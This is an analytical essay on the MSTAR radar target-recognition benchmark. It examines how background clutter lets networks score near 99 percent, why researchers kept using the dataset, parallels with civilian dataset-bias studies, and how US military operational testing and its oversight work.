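The Army can collect fresh test data at every exercise because it knows where its own vehicles are. Most academic researchers have no vehicles, aircraft or radar of their own, so they test on images that someone else recorded. For radar, they have usually used MSTAR, which has been the field's main benchmark for more than 25 years, even though Schumacher and Rosenbach had reported the problem with its clutter by 2004.

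### How long the standard test has lasted

Researchers took up the public MSTAR images quickly. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) listed papers that used them in *Publications involving the MSTAR Public Release Data* (2004), which has 152 numbered entries. About 140 remain without the repeats, nearly all from before 2004. Researchers were therefore already in the habit of using the images when Schumacher and Rosenbach gave their warning. They also gave it at a NATO symposium, where few machine learning researchers would have come across it.

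Shaya's list of studies on the clutter problem has no entries between 2005 and 2018, when two groups examined what neural networks were using to recognize targets. The list may be incomplete, but a thirteen-year gap suggests that few people followed up on the earlier studies.

Opinions of MSTAR still differ widely. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition*, from May 2026, calls it a "challenging benchmark", although networks have scored about 99 percent on its standard test for years. Milligan (2026), in *On the Utility and Limitations of the MSTAR Dataset*, considers it excellent for learning to build classifiers but poor for checking whether they will work in the field. Milligan's reasons are that every target sits alone in the center of a fixed-size chip, on a plain background.

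That judgment is sound, but one of the results behind it is not usable. Milligan reports that a network trained on MSTAR scored only 41 percent on ATRNet-STAR. The results table lists tanks, howitzers and armored carriers, but ATRNet-STAR contains 40 types of civilian vehicle. Four of the listed types are also missing from Milligan's own MSTAR test. It is unclear which images produced the 41 percent, so the figure can't be used as evidence about either dataset.

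### What the popular tests leave unchanged

In their survey, Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf found that the vast majority of papers report at least one extended test in addition to the easy test. The table lists the tests they found most often.

| Test | What differs from the training images |
|---|---|
| Ten types, several BMP-2s and T-72s | Depression angle of 15 degrees instead of 17 |
| Ten types, one vehicle each | Depression angle of 15 degrees instead of 17 |
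| Three types, several BMP-2s and T-72s | Depression angle of 15 degrees instead of 17 |
| Steeper view, three types | Depression angle of 30 or 45 degrees |
| Vehicle versions | Other individual vehicles of the same type |
| Noise | Artificial noise |
| Occlusion | 10 to 50 percent of the target artificially hidden |
| Resolution | Detail reduced in steps from 0.3 to 0.7 meters |

Some of these tests are hard. The survey lists 18 methods tested at 45 degrees, with scores from 36 to 92 percent. The listed scores average 73 percent, although the survey's text gives 76 percent. Researchers were therefore using a test that separated good methods from bad ones by tens of points.

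None of the eight tests is designed to move the vehicles to new ground. For the noise, occlusion and resolution tests, researchers alter the standard chips with software, so each vehicle stays on the same patch of grass. The occlusion test could even favor a network that recognizes the grass around a tank over one that recognizes the tank itself, because hiding half of the tank hurts only the second network.

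The survey also shows how easy it is to know about the clutter problem and still underestimate it. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf put background correlation first among MSTAR's flaws. But the top methods used chips cropped to many different sizes, and they took this as a sign that the background mattered less on the one-vehicle test. Each method had been tested at only one size, as they acknowledge elsewhere in the survey, so the comparison mixes the effect of the crop with that of the method. Even the smallest common crop, 64 pixels wide, is about 60 percent ground and shadow if the vehicle measures 40 by 40 pixels.

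### Scarce data

Cost is the most obvious reason for staying with MSTAR. Liu and colleagues needed from April 2023 to October 2024 to plan, record and process ATRNet-STAR, and they hired a company in Beijing to do the recording and labeling. Few university groups could afford that. Yu (2022), a radar researcher at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, writes in the review *Automatic Target Recognition from an Engineering Perspective* that getting suitable target data is in many cases impossible.

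Anyone who looked for another set of radar images of vehicles would have found something like this:

| Dataset | Year | Contents | Drawback as a replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| QinetiQ | 2004 | 4,006 recorded images of 9 types | Not listed as open |
| CV Domes | 2010 | 10 civilian types | Simulated, and supplied as raw radar data |
| Gotcha | 2012 | 13 civilian types | Supplied as raw radar data |
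| SARSIM | 2017 | 21,168 images of 14 types | Simulated |
| SAMPLE | 2019 | 2,690 images of 10 types | Half simulated, half from MSTAR |
| ATRNet-STAR | 2025 | 40 civilian types | No military vehicles |

Schumacher and Rosenbach exposed MSTAR's weakness by comparing it with the QinetiQ images, which had stronger clutter and off-center vehicles. A reader who accepted their warning in 2004 had no other dataset to switch to, since Liu and colleagues don't list the QinetiQ set among the open ones.

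MSTAR also has advantages over many later datasets. Liu and colleagues point out that it has similar numbers of images for each type and includes the phase of the radar echoes, which some methods need and many datasets leave out. *Studying the Effects of Self-Attention on SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2024) uses only MSTAR, explaining that single-target datasets are scarce and that MSTAR's uniform resolution allows a fair comparison.

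The scarcity of data explains why researchers kept using the MSTAR images, but not why they didn't change how they used them. Blanking out the vehicles and retraining requires no new data, so anyone with the images could have done this check in 2004. If data had been the only obstacle, the check would have become routine long before Shaya proposed it in 2026.

### Comparable scores and the pull of 99 percent

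Researchers have to show that a new method beats older ones, which already have MSTAR scores. Copying those scores from earlier papers takes minutes, but running the older methods on a new dataset means finding their code, which is often missing, or rewriting it. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* found that between 2020 and 2024 remote sensing produced about as many papers a year as computer vision, but had only about a quarter as many public code repositories.

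The copied scores are less comparable than they look because more than 17 versions of the standard test are in use, so two papers can report "MSTAR accuracy" for different sets of vehicles. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf found an average accuracy of 96.5 percent on the ten-type test with several BMP-2s and T-72s, and 99.1 percent on the version with one vehicle per type. This difference of 2.6 percentage points is larger than the gain from most new methods.

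Scores this high also leave almost nothing to measure. The one-vehicle test has 2,425 chips, so a method with 99.1 percent accuracy gets about 22 of them wrong. The standard error of its score is

√(0.991 × 0.009 / 2,425) ≈ 0.0019,

or about 0.2 percentage points. A rival at 99.3 percent gets five more chips right, which could easily be luck. Neural networks as a group beat sparse representation, an older approach that describes each test image as a mix of a few training images, by 0.7 points. That is 17 chips.

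A test that can no longer rank methods is still convenient for an author, because nearly any competent network will match the best published results. Training a network to ignore clutter can also lower its score, as most of the networks that Peng and colleagues trained this way lost a little accuracy on the ordinary test. An author who submits such a network has to explain why a lower score is better, and a reviewer who doesn't know about the clutter may not be convinced.

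This incentive is probably a stronger reason than the cost of data, because it also explains why so few people ran the checks that took little effort. The evidence for it is indirect, though, because authors seldom say why they chose a test and nobody seems to have asked them.

### Evaluators and authors

University researchers and the people who evaluated the MSTAR program knew each other's work, so a lack of contact probably doesn't explain why practice changed slowly. Eighteen entries on the AFRL list come from a single 1999 conference volume. It included Ross and Mossing's lessons from the program's evaluations alongside university papers, one of them on recognizing MSTAR vehicles with turned turrets and different equipment. A year earlier, Ross and other evaluators had also written the standard experiments that academics went on to use with the public images.

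Inside the program, somebody other than the developer ran the test, but the public data came without a separate evaluator. A university researcher downloads the training and test images together, picks one of the many versions of the dataset, tunes the method and reports the result.

Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf proposed a fixed MSTAR benchmark with hidden labels, like the ones that robotics researchers use to compare navigation software. Anyone could find the labels by matching the test chips to the public images, so the organizers would need unpublished images. These may exist, since the Air Force never released the whole collection. But even then, a network could score well by recognizing the ground if each vehicle stood on the same ground in the hidden images as in the public ones.

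Yu describes a different separation, between researchers and users. Many people who work on recognition methods have little chance to learn about the military task as a whole or take part in planning it. Yu also argues that a recognizer's accuracy is a property of the whole system, including its sensor, so it can't be reduced to one statistic from a dataset. Yu considers test methods for these systems still immature.

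A laboratory at China's National University of Defense Technology had access to radars in service, which most researchers lack. According to Yu, it tested ship recognition on these radars from 2001 to 2006, adjusting the software during the trials, and reached an average accuracy above 85 percent. That is lower than the 99 percent on MSTAR, but it is better evidence of how the software worked in use. The figure is still favorable, because the developers used the same trials to improve the system and to measure its accuracy.

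### The case for keeping MSTAR

Researchers know much of what they do about the clutter problem because they shared one set of images. Different groups reported very different scores from clutter alone, and since they used the same images, the differences had to come from their networks and methods. If each group had used its own data, it would have been much harder to tell whether the methods or the datasets caused the differences.

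MSTAR is also free, small and familiar. A student can use it to find out in an afternoon whether a new program works at all, and a network that fails on it is unlikely to do well on anything harder. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* says that scores have nearly reached their ceiling but that such datasets are still valuable for standardized comparison. Milligan also wants to keep MSTAR as a controlled sandbox for developing software.

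Replacing MSTAR with the larger ATRNet-STAR dataset wouldn't remove the fault, because the standard split of ATRNet-STAR has a ground shortcut too. Agreeing on one version of the MSTAR test would be more useful, with papers reporting each network's accuracy on ordinary chips, on chips with other clutter swapped in, and on vehicles that were not in the training set. The public images already allow all three measurements, although the standard set has spare vehicles only for the BMP-2 and T-72.

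### The same faults in civilian datasets

Civilian researchers ran into similar problems with far more data. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Torralba and Efros trained a classifier to identify which of twelve well-known photo collections a picture came from. It was right 39 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for guessing. Many of these collections were supposed to represent the visual world in general, so they should have been hard to tell apart. Datasets could still be told apart in 2024, when Zhuang Liu and Kaiming He repeated the experiment with three much larger and more varied collections. A modern network scored 84.7 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

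These results, like the background-only scores on MSTAR, prove that the pictures contain an unintended cue, but they don't prove that a classifier trained for another purpose relies on it.

John Zech and colleagues came closer to showing reliance on a shortcut in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018). They used X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, where about 1 percent showed pneumonia, and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34 percent did. A network correctly identified an image's source more than 99.9 percent of the time.

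Their measure was the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the network ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random one without it. A network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from them and 0.815 on images from Indiana University. The first score is less impressive than it seems. About 92 percent of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about 80 percent of those without it from the NIH. For a cue with only two values, the area is the average of those two shares, so a program that knew the hospital and nothing about lungs would have scored

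(0.92 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.86.

Zech and colleagues then chose subsets of the images so that only the pneumonia rates differed. When the two hospitals had equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as on images from those two hospitals. When the rates differed tenfold, its score on the two hospitals' images rose, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. Few radar studies have changed a single cue this cleanly. Zech and colleagues had a third hospital to test on, while most MSTAR researchers had nothing comparable.

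In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Alexander D'Amour and colleagues trained fifty networks that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. Their scores on ordinary test photographs were nearly identical, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, but on coarsely pixelated versions the standard deviation was more than 2 points. A developer therefore could not use an ordinary test to choose among the fifty. The same was true of the MSTAR networks AM-CNN and ConvNeXtTiny, which had similar scores but relied on clutter to very different degrees.

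People working on target recognition made some of these points first. The contractor who complained in 1966 that companies picked flattering photographs was 45 years ahead of Torralba and Efros, and Schumacher and Rosenbach were seven years ahead. Ross and colleagues proposed changing one factor at a time in 1995. But the four civilian papers do not appear to build on any of the radar work, and they added methods of their own, such as the hospital experiment and the fifty identical networks.

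Ideas have moved more clearly from civilian machine learning to target recognition. Shaya cites Geirhos and colleagues on shortcuts, and Milligan cites them as well as Torralba and Efros. Milligan does not cite the 2004 radar paper, so even a 2026 critic of MSTAR took the general lesson from civilian photographs and missed the measurement made on MSTAR itself.

### What independent military testing adds

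US law requires more testing for a major weapon than a journal requires for a paper. A major program must complete an operational test before full-rate production. The law defines this as a field test under realistic combat conditions with typical military users, so a score on stored image chips would not qualify, and neither would an assessment based only on computer modeling or simulation. With narrow exceptions, the contractor's employees may not help conduct the test.

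The Pentagon has added rules for software that learns. Its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires new testing when machine learning changes how a fielded system operates. In December 2024, it issued a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The retesting rule would matter for a recognizer like Maven's, which suppliers retrained during a war. But the directive covers weapons, and software that only marks objects on an analyst's screen can fall outside it. Programs on the Pentagon's faster route for buying software also don't automatically count as major programs.

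Congress created an office in 1983 to oversee operational tests and report on them to lawmakers and the defense secretary. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office to 46 people, about half its previous size, and ended its contractor support. The Pentagon called parts of the office's work redundant and expected to save more than $300 million a year. The Army, Navy and Air Force still have their own test organizations, so tests can continue, but fewer people outside those services now check whether the tests are realistic. AI systems need more of that checking than most equipment because their failures depend heavily on the choice of test conditions.

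Independent testers can use vehicles and places that the developer has never recorded, which the public MSTAR test lacks. But being independent doesn't guarantee that they will. The MSTAR program's own evaluators reported nearly perfect scores in 1997 under conditions close to those in training. If an outside team parks each vehicle where the developer's crew parked it, a network that recognizes the ground will still pass.
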